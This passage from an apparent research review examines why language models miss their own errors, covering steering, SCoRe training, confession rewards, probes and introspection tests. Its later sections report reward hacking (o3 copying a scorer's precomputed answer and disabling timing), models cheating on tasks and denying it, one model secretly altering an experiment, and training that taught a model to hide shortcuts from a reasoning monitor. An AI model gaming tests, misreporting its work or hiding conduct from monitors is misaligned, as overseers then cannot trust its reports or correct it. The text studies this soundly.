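Subtracting *d* helped in five of the six rows, while the random direction usually did nothing. The exception was Llama on trivial questions, where the random direction reduced accuracy to zero. It is fairer to compare that result for *d* with no steering, which makes the gain 35 points, not 49. For Qwen on trivial questions, adding *d* worked as well as subtracting it, so that row does not support the theory.

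Tsui calculated *d* from the school problems alone, but it also had an effect on the other two sets, so it isn't tied to one kind of question. From the middle layers onward, the directions calculated from the three sets were more alike than expected by chance.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of replies, because it shows that changing the internal state changes behaviour. But the direction accounts for only part of the gap. On the school problems, subtracting three times *d* closed about 38% of the gap for Llama and 18% for Qwen. Since *d* is the average difference between the two versions, subtracting it once should be enough to move a typical activation from one state to the other, but this raised Llama's accuracy on school problems only from 1.9% to 3.4%. A larger change may be needed because the intervention affects one token in one layer, and the role label is still available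 to the model from other tokens and in other layers.

Steering too strongly caused problems in Llama. At five times *d*, its accuracy on trivial questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%, though Qwen's accuracy on school problems rose to 60.8%. At this strength, Llama also occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its own text were a user's message that needed a reply.

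The direction *d* reflects the change of turn as well as the change of label, and steering with it can make a model open a new turn. Part of the effect of steering may therefore come from prompting the model to continue.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar direction by a different method in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 conversations, first as the user and then as the assistant, and took the difference in activations. Steering the model towards the user role made its messages shorter and more casual, most strongly at layers 11 to 13, close to the layer Tsui used. Strong steering again overshot, making the simulated users give up on conversations too early. The two directions come from different models and contrasts, so this supports the general idea that models represent conversational roles in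 their middle layers, but not the claim that the role controls correction.

### A second route to correction

If "Wait" worked by making the model treat its text as someone else's, it should move the activations along the conversational-role direction. Tsui measured an average shift towards the user's side of 0.09*d* for Llama and 0.01*d* for Qwen, whereas steering needed about 3*d* for a clear effect. Yet "Wait" raised Qwen's accuracy on the real solutions from 14.1% to 44.2%, much more than steering did.

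The word "wait" therefore seems to work in another way. Tsui suggests that the model learned to associate it with reconsideration during pretraining, the earlier stage of training on huge amounts of ordinary text, where "wait" is often followed by a reconsideration.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model breaks off and tries something else. They gave the same text to Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek had made the reasoning model, and recorded its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each break. From those activations they calculated a direction that made the reasoning model backtrack more when they added it to that model's activations. Adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect.

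The direction did more than raise the probability of words like "wait". It seems to represent something more abstract that the base model already computes and that reasoning training then connects to a new action. This would help explain how Tsui changed a model so much with a few thousand examples that were mostly not about mathematics.

The direction that Ward and colleagues found was active in much of the text where no backtracking followed, and even random noise made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. They think the direction is one of several signals that together lead to backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model.

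In that same model, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found a small set of internal features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) examined two other reasoning models layer by layer as they wrote "Wait". Words such as "but" and "however" became likely in the middle layers, before "Wait" overtook them near the final layer. Chen and colleagues may therefore have failed to predict corrections because they used activity from the final layer rather than an earlier one.

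### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot mathematically. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model keeps writing.

If every step multiplied a disturbance by 1.01, it would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps. If every step multiplied it by 0.99, it would shrink to about a third. A model's internal state has thousands of dimensions, so the theory replaces the single number with a matrix, *J*ₜ, that describes how a small change in the state at step *t* − 1 alters the state at step *t*. Multiplying these matrices over *T* steps gives

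*F* = *J*₁*J*₂ … *J*ₜ, with the last factor taken at *t* = *T*.

The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue, and it determines whether disturbances grow or shrink when *F* is applied repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. They argue that the error then grows until the model is as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one.

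The theory's three main assumptions are that the matrices are bounded, that the largest eigenvalue is unique, and that the state at each token equals the state at the previous token plus an update. The third is wrong for the language models in question, which are transformers. In a transformer, such updates add up from layer to layer within one token. The next token starts from its own representation and draws on earlier tokens through a separate mechanism called attention.

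Even if its assumptions hold, the theory doesn't explain why models miss errors in their own output that they correct elsewhere. The proof treats an internal error as a disturbance of the model's state and an external error as fixed tokens in the prompt. In Tsui's test, both are fixed tokens that differ only in place and label. The definition of ρ includes neither place nor label, so the theory can't account for the difference in correction.

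The account of "Wait" has a similar problem. According to Petrova and Vejsiu, a marker triggers correction if its relative effect on the state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Their theorem predicts a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word would trigger correction. To reproduce the 89.3% reduction, they set ρ to 0.95, a value at which the theorem predicts no blind spot. The two ordinary language models they tested had values of 1.22 and 1.31.

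The reported experiments don't make up for this. The main results give an average blind spot of 64.5% without intervention, exactly the figure Tsui obtained for a different group of 14 models. The paper's own four language models have rates of 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. The paper also describes its improvement over earlier methods as consistent with a "guideline for theoretical papers", which is an odd standard for a measurement. It gives little reason to think that it has found the cause of the blind spot, though errors may well tend to reinforce themselves as a model writes.

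### Training a model to revise its answer

Work on training models to review their answers began before anyone had measured the blind spot. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method for training a model to improve its answer when asked to check it. SCoRe addresses review in a later turn and doesn't teach a model to interrupt itself partway through an answer.

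"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" first tried supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 1.5 Flash. One version, STaR, trained on the model's own successful revisions. Another, Pair-SFT, paired wrong and right answers to the same question. The table converts the results into counts out of the 500 maths problems in the test.

| Training | Accuracy before and after review | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
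|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% → 41.4% | 23 | 79 |
| STaR | 55.4% → 41.2% | 27 | 98 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% → 54.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pair-SFT with added right answers | 55.0% → 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% → 64.4% | 29 | 7 |

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why fine-tuning fell short. The first is that the examples contain mistakes the model made before training. Training changes which mistakes it makes, and its skill at correcting the old ones carries over poorly to the new ones. In one test, Pair-SFT raised a model's success at repairing programs by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the model reviewed its own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

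Tsui's fine-tuning result warrants caution for the same reason. The test used only planted errors, and a model that has learned to correct those may not have become equally good at correcting its own.

The other reason is that a model can score well in training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, led to the same result.

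SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, training rewards only the second answer and penalises any change in how the model writes its first. This pulls the two attempts apart. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, *r*₁ and *r*₂, each worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second also earns a bonus of

α(*r*₂ − *r*₁).

If α is 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus of 2, turning a right one into a wrong one brings a penalty of 2, and leaving the result unchanged adds nothing. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, while two right answers earn only 2, so a model could increase its reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. Kumar and colleagues don't seem to have had this problem on maths, where accuracy on the first attempt rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

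Reviewing its own answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The number of wrong answers corrected rose only from 23 to 29. The review prompt included the words "might be an error in the solution above", the kind of wording that Liu and colleagues blamed for needless changes, so SCoRe may mostly have taught the model to resist the suggestion that its answer might be wrong.

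On programming, the gain looks more like real correction. In a test of another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, review after SCoRe training repaired 15.2% of all the problems, up from 7.9% before, and raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. SCoRe also did better than taking the most common answer from the same number of solutions, which many earlier methods had failed to do. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer gained 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions for revisions gained 10.5.

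Later methods use the same idea. Among those Petrova and Vejsiu discuss, S²R also uses reinforcement learning to train a model to verify and correct answers, and ReVISE trains a model to verify its own output before refining it.

### Rewarding an accurate verdict

SCoRe rewards a model for a better second answer but does not train it to judge whether the first was right. DeepSeek included that judgment in the training of a model that writes mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that when they asked their proof-writing model to write and assess a proof in one reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even if a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model failed to judge finished work, much like the models in Khullar and colleagues' study that gave inflated ratings to a patch when they rated it in the reply that produced it. But only the verifier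 had been trained to find flaws, so authorship was not the only difference between it and the proof writer.

To build the verifier, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and predicted its score, and received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score. It could therefore be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if the flaws it reported did not exist, so they trained a second checker, a "meta-verifier", to assess whether those flaws were real. With its help, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself supplied these ratings.

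The proof writer then had to follow each proof with an analysis of its own. If the output had the right format, its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the verdict) × (quality of the analysis).

A model that writes a worthless proof, with a true score of 0, earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect and 0.24 if it admits the proof fails and correctly explains why. A perfect proof with an accurate analysis earns 1. The model therefore gains by admitting a flaw but gains much more by fixing it before it finishes, which also gives it a reason not to continue past an error.

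The trained model could use these verdicts to improve its proofs and identify the better ones. On problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad, Shao and colleagues ran 32 separate attempts at each problem and let the model revise each proof up to seven times. The proofs improved with more rounds of revision, and those the model itself scored highest were much better than average.

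With a far larger search, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. These results are weaker evidence about self-assessment within a reply, because the search began with 64 proofs per problem and the model checked each one 64 times in separate runs, which is closer to review in a fresh context. Shao and colleagues also don't report how often the model wrongly approved its own proofs before and after the training, which would be the most direct measure of whether the training had closed the gap.

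### Confessions

DeepSeek's reward combines the quality of the work with the accuracy of the verdict. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that scores them separately. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession", a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting a violation can't lower the reward for the answer, so the model has no incentive to hide it.

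In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but its counts were wrong. The first sentence, labelled 12, has 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it concealed or missed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of all cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

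Separating the rewards still worked when OpenAI used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both the answer and the confession. Over training, the model got better at fooling the judge with its answers, which actually got worse, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is easier than inventing a false account that will convince a judge.

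Confessions partly address how a model judges its finished work, but they don't repair the answer, and the training was a small-scale proof of concept. They are designed for a somewhat different failure, in which a model takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. A model that overlooks a planted "1 + 1 = 3" would be in the second situation, where a reward for honesty can do little because the model doesn't know there is an error to report.

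## What a later catch shows about what the model knew when it acted

From outside, a model that doesn't realise it has made a mistake looks much like one that knows and carries on. A model can be said to have known about its error in several senses, and most later catches support only the weakest of them. People often try to tell the two cases apart by asking the model afterwards, and if it agrees that its statement was wrong, they conclude that it knew all along.

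### Three claims about knowledge

Suppose a model writes that 13 × 745 = 9677, and later, in reply to a question, says that 13 does not divide 9677.

When a model later catches an error in its own output, that is good evidence that it can identify the error under some prompt, provided that it doesn't reject true statements just as readily.

The representation claim is that the model's activations already carried the information that the product was false as the model wrote it. A later answer cannot establish this by itself, because the model may have worked out the truth only when someone asked.

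The use claim is that this information could have changed what the model wrote at that moment, but didn't. It needs even more evidence, because researchers can detect information in a network even when that information isn't connected to anything that affects the output.

Only the use claim amounts to task-time knowledge, which is information the model represented and could have used while producing the output. The difference affects what developers can do about errors. If a model can recognise its errors only when asked, developers have to arrange for someone or something to ask. If it represents the errors as it writes, a monitor could flag them by reading the model's activations. If it could also use that information as it writes, training might teach it to do so.

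### Hallucination snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9677 was prime. It is, but GPT-4 said it wasn't and offered 13 × 745 as proof, though that product is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 said that 13 was not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues call the false factorization a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model makes to support an earlier one but rejects when the statement appears alone.

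The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 one-way flights and asked whether they connected two cities. The answer was always no in the second and third sets. Whenever a model got a question wrong, the researchers picked out the false claim in its explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session.

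| Questions | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims rejected later | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims rejected later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 74.8% | 92.5% | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| Senators | 87.0% | 74.3% | 30.6% | 68.6% |
| Flights | 88.4% | 94.3% | 82.0% | 96.6% |
| Average | 83.4% | 87.0% | 60.1% | 67.4% |

ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, rejected nearly all of its invented flights but accepted almost two thirds of its false factors. It could check a flight just by looking for it in the list, but checking a factor required division. So for most of the false factors, the test doesn't show even that ChatGPT could recognize the error afterward.

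GPT-4's catches are also easy to over-interpret. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, so GPT-4 typically committed to an answer before writing any working. Proving that 9677 is prime by division means ruling out all 25 primes up to its square root, which is about 98. GPT-4's later answer about 13 rules out only one of them. The catch therefore shows that GPT-4 could recognise the false factor, but it gives almost no evidence that GPT-4 could have known the number was prime when it wrote "No". Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that no transformer can settle such a question in a single step once the numbers are large enough.

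Asking the models to think step by step before answering reduced the average error rate to 3.9% for GPT-4 and 9.4% for ChatGPT. This suggests that most of the wrong answers came from committing too early. But GPT-4 still made 37 mistakes on the prime-number questions, and in 35 of them it later rejected a claim from its own working. Evidently, an error partway through the working can also lead to further errors.

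The representation claim is better supported for the false factor than for the first "No". In the follow-up on primes, the researchers asked for only a yes or no, so GPT-4 rejected 13 without writing out any working. If it could do that in one step in the second session, it could in principle have done so when it wrote "13" in the first.

There is no evidence, however, that the model knew the factor was wrong when it wrote the reply. Once a reply has begun by saying that the number can be factored, a plausible factor is a likely continuation, and a model can predict one without checking that it divides the number. Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing to training models to continue text consistently with what came before.

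### What a separate question adds

Every claim in the follow-up sessions was false, so a model that said "no" to everything would have scored 100%. A model that knew nothing specific about 9677 could also reasonably guess that it isn't divisible by 13, since only one whole number in 13 is.

The senator questions were even easier to pass by luck. The researchers asked separately whether the senator had represented the state and whether he had attended the college, and one "no" was enough to pass. Answering both by coin toss would produce at least one "no" 75% of the time, and GPT-4 scored 74.3%. The score alone can't rule out guessing, but GPT-4 probably wasn't guessing. In a published example, it correctly confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire, then named the college he had actually attended.

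The missing control is a set of true claims worded the same way. Suppose GPT-4 rejects 87 of 100 false factors. If it rejects 5 of 100 true ones, a rejection is about 17 times as likely when the factor is false, which would be strong evidence that it recognizes the false ones. If it rejects 60 of the true ones, the ratio is only 1.45, and GPT-4 is mostly rejecting factors whether or not they are true.

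A separate question also changes other things that could produce a catch by themselves.

| What the question adds | How it could produce a catch | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A cue that something may be wrong | The model doubts whatever it is asked about | Ask about true claims in the same words |
| A single isolated claim | The experimenter has already found the error | Ask about every claim in the answer |
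| Extra computation | The model works out the truth for the first time | Allow only a one-word reply, and separately let the model solve the problem again without seeing the error |
| Another role and a new context | The text is no longer under the model's label or next to its first answer | Ask in the original conversation, with the claim still in the model's turn |

Zhang and colleagues met one of these conditions for the primes by limiting the reply to one word. They also gave the model each claim on its own. Models are often poor at locating errors, so GPT-4 might have rejected far fewer false claims if asked to find what was wrong in its whole explanation.

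The change of context matters most for the snowballing explanation. If GPT-4 gave a false factor because it had already said "No", it should be less likely to reject that factor while the "No" is still in its context. A direct test would ask about true and false factors in both the original conversation and a new one, always requiring one-word replies. If the model rejected more false factors in the new conversation but no more true ones, that would show that its earlier answer had made false factors harder to reject. Even then, the experiment would measure only whether the model can recognize a false factor when asked.

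### Getting closer to the moment of writing

Evidence about what a model represented when it wrote an error is better the closer the test is to that moment. A separate question in a new session is the furthest away. Relabelling, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, keeps the original conversation but puts the copied claim in a new message, so the result still concerns what the model can do after the error.

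Steering comes closer because it adds no text and acts while the model processes the error. Tsui's models corrected more errors under steering, which showed that they were capable of correcting them and gives some support to the use claim. But steering puts the model into a new state, so what the model does there doesn't settle what it represented in the ordinary run.

The most direct evidence for the representation claim comes from recording the activations while the model makes its mistake. This avoids the problems with asking the model a separate question. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the answer is right. A successful probe cannot establish the use claim, though, because that requires intervening to change the signal the probe detects and showing that the answer changes as a result.

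### Reading correctness from activations

Work on such signals predates most research on the blind spot. In February 2024, Duan, Yang and Tam reported in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* that the internal states of LLaMA models differed between genuine and fabricated answers. Later that year, Orgad and colleagues gave a stronger interpretation of this kind of evidence in the title of their paper, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*.

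More recently, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested both whether the signal exists and whether it can repair anything. Their probe estimates the probability that a solution is wrong as

σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* and *b* are values learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. They trained the probe on 100 competition-style maths problems and tested it on 200 others.

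For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe separated correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. That confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Even with only the first step of the solution, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that used the words of that step reached 0.59.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors from the first step and conceal them. Their probe does seem to find real information, but this conclusion goes too far. They report that the signal is present before any error appears in the text, and a model cannot detect a mistake it hasn't yet made. The probe may instead be picking up that the problem is hard for this model, which would predict failure quite well even if the model weren't aware of any particular error.

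To test whether the probe's error scores only reflected problem difficulty, they had models solve 50 problems five times each and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B's wrong solutions had an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for its right ones, so difficulty cannot fully explain the scores. However, this comparison rests on only 18 problems, and the gap was smaller in Qwen2.5-14B (0.50 and 0.45). In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the scores did not differ significantly.

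Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-3B solved each problem 12 times, and the probe chose the solution it rated least likely to be wrong. This gave the right answer for 62% of problems. Picking a solution at random gave 56%, taking the most common answer gave 75%, and a perfect selector would have reached 88%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. If the probe had mainly detected errors in particular solutions, it should have done much better at choosing among them. Its high AUROC probably comes largely from telling hard problems from easy ones.

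The evidence for concealment is also weak, because a classifier that counts words can't assess mathematics well. A competent reader might have seen signs of trouble in many of the first steps that the classifier couldn't classify. A fairer comparison would give the same text to another strong model. The 0.95 was also the highest score on new problems, and the other four models that Yuan and colleagues tested this way scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

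*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a design that could distinguish a hard problem from a bad step. The model continues several times from each point in a solution, and the researchers record how often it reaches the right answer. If 8 of 10 continuations succeed from the third step but only 1 of 10 from the fourth, the solution went wrong at the fourth step. If the problem is simply too hard, the success rate is low from the start. A probe trained to find the bad step has a target much closer to "this is where I went wrong" than a probe trained to predict whether the final answer is correct.

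### Whether the model could have used the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use their signal to improve the model's answers. Pushing activations away from the direction that the probe associated with errors changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Prompting for a revision only when the answer was wrong raised it by one point. Copying activations from a correct solution into a new attempt reduced accuracy sharply. When they blended the two sets of activations equally, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero.

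They describe the signal as diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it reflects how well the computation is going but can't be used to change it. This is a good reason not to infer that the model could have acted on the signal just because a probe can read it. If their description is right, a wrong answer with a high error score is not a case of the model ignoring something it knew.

But the four failed attempts don't rule out that another would work. Blending the activations broke the model's output altogether, so that test was too crude to show much about errors. In the same series, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 33% to 47%, though the set of problems appears to have been very small.

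Training might also create a connection that editing can't, as Ward and colleagues' results on backtracking suggest. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own error signal might close the gap, but they did not try it. If it worked, it would show that training can make the information usable, though the original model might still have had no way to use it.

### Disowning a planted word

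A model's later answer is better evidence of what it knew when it acted if the answer depends on its internal states from that time. This is possible in the original conversation, where attention lets the model draw on the internal states of earlier tokens. In a new conversation, the model gets only the text, so if it catches the error there, it cannot be remembering that it noticed the error before.

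In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025), Lindsey tested whether Claude models consult these earlier states. Lindsey prefilled a reply with a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", and in the next turn asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model said the word was an accident. Lindsey then injected a representation of "bread" into the activations before the prefilled reply and asked again. This time, the model said the word was intentional.

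The text was the same in both versions, so the difference in the answers must have come from the earlier activations. A claim about remembered errors would need this kind of link between earlier activations and later answers. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the link most strongly.

The experiment concerns whether the model intended a word, not whether a statement is true. When a model makes its own mistake, the state before the mistake produced it, so a check for intention would find no mismatch and might lead the model to stand by the error. This could be one reason models respond differently to planted errors and natural ones, though Lindsey did not test this.

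A model can deny having written a sentence merely because of how it reads, so a denial doesn't always indicate such a memory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in the prefill study by Wang and colleagues, an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models said planted text wasn't theirs, while a clash with their usual preferences mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer.

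Models may detect that something unusual happened more reliably than they can say what it was. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated a related experiment of Lindsey's on large open models. They injected a concept and asked whether the model detected anything unusual. The models could detect that something had happened even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they made up an answer. By analogy, a model that says "something was off in that step" could be right that there was a problem but wrong about what it was.

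### Gamed tasks and later disapproval

People make the same inference about conduct. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described models that scored well by exploiting the tests instead of doing the work. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code searched the scoring software for the answer that the scorer had already calculated, then returned that answer. It also disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to run almost instantly.

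METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its shortcuts were in line with what the user wanted.

The ten answers show that o3 could recognize, when asked, that the plan went against the user's intention. But METR asked in a separate question that singled out the plan and brought up the user's intention, which o3 might not have considered while it was working. METR does not report asking o3 the same question about honest solutions. However, o3 defended some shortcuts, so the question didn't force a "no".

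Better evidence comes from what o3 wrote before anyone asked. It left a comment in its code explaining that if it could see the precomputed reference answer, "we simply return it". It had therefore represented the shortcut as a shortcut while taking it. METR also reviewed reasoning that OpenAI shared from earlier runs, and in the flagged examples the model discussed the exploits in much the same terms.

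METR also tested whether o3 took the user's wishes into account by adding instructions to another task, such as not to cheat or to solve it in the intended way, and running each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to game the task in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences. In the runs with an explicit ban on cheating, o3 had the user's wishes in its context as it worked, but it may not have counted its own plan as cheating.

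To claim that a model used information when it acted, we need evidence that the information could have changed its behaviour. *Why do models task game* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's decision to game a task depends causally on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

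If one sentence about being measured stops most of the cheating, Fable 5.2 must have been able to tell the shortcut from the intended solution while it worked, and to act on the difference. This is better evidence that the model could use what it knew than any later admission would be. The sentence might also have changed how the model understood the task, since mentioning behaviour hints that behaviour counts. The result comes from one artificial environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

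Rates of gaming now vary widely between models, so the figures for o3 are a poor guide to current models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%.

Models do not always disapprove of their conduct when asked. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A denial is therefore poor evidence that a model was unaware of what it did. How someone asks can matter too. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment and disclosed the change only when asked about it directly.

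For some purposes, it is better to ignore what the model knew. When NIST, the US standards institute, looks for cheating in evaluations, it says it doesn't try to establish whether the model understood that a solution broke the task's unstated rules. Evaluators can then count such solutions without first settling that question.

### Learned silence

A mention of the problem in the model's reasoning at the time, such as o3's comment, is useful evidence that the model knew about it, even if admissions and denials are both unreliable. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that the model didn't know, because a model may learn in training to leave such things out.

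Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a clear example, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, the process that penalised shortcuts could also see the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicated shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

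As a rough illustration, if the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 over the same number of tasks at the end, the number it did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone judging the run by the language in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

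In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from that process, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the silence. Google measured deliberate shortcuts, so the result doesn't directly apply to ordinary mistakes. But a model might similarly learn not to mention its mistakes if its training rewarded replies that looked confident and free of corrections.

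A model that doesn't mention an error may not have noticed it, may have worked out the right value without saying so, or may have been discouraged by training from mentioning such things. Even without such training, a model's written reasoning can leave out part of what it did, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) suggests. A probe or a change to the situation may reveal something that the reasoning doesn't.

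### Explanations written after the answer is known

Models also explain their errors at length when asked why they made them. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested how reliable such explanations are. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered a question about happiness by hand. Six models tried to match each answer to its author, and Lee then gave them the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, so a model that associates formality with age would get it wrong.

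| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

The accuracy and confidence figures come from the version without added context, and guessing would give 33% accuracy. DeepSeek V4 was by far the most self-critical model, as well as the least accurate and the most confident. It began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Lee concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible writing than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

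The contrast depends heavily on DeepSeek. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and as confident as DeepSeek but hardly ever mentioned stereotypes, so self-critical models are not always worse. DeepSeek also had more errors to explain than Claude. Lee counted a word stem rather than having people judge the explanations, and three texts on one topic are too few to show how often models make this mistake.

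Lee's scepticism is still reasonable, because a model needs no memory of its reasoning to write such an explanation. When it writes one, it has the texts, its wrong answer and the right answer in front of it. Anyone with the same information could guess that formal writing had suggested an older author. DeepSeek's explanation might be correct, but its fluency isn't evidence of that.

One way to check whether a model has privileged access to its own reasoning would be to give a different model the same texts and wrong matches and ask it to explain the errors. If its explanations were just as specific and accurate, the original model's explanations would not be evidence of such access. An explanation is accurate if it correctly predicts what would change the answer. For example, if a model says that formal wording misled it about the author's age, rewriting the passage informally should change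 its guess.
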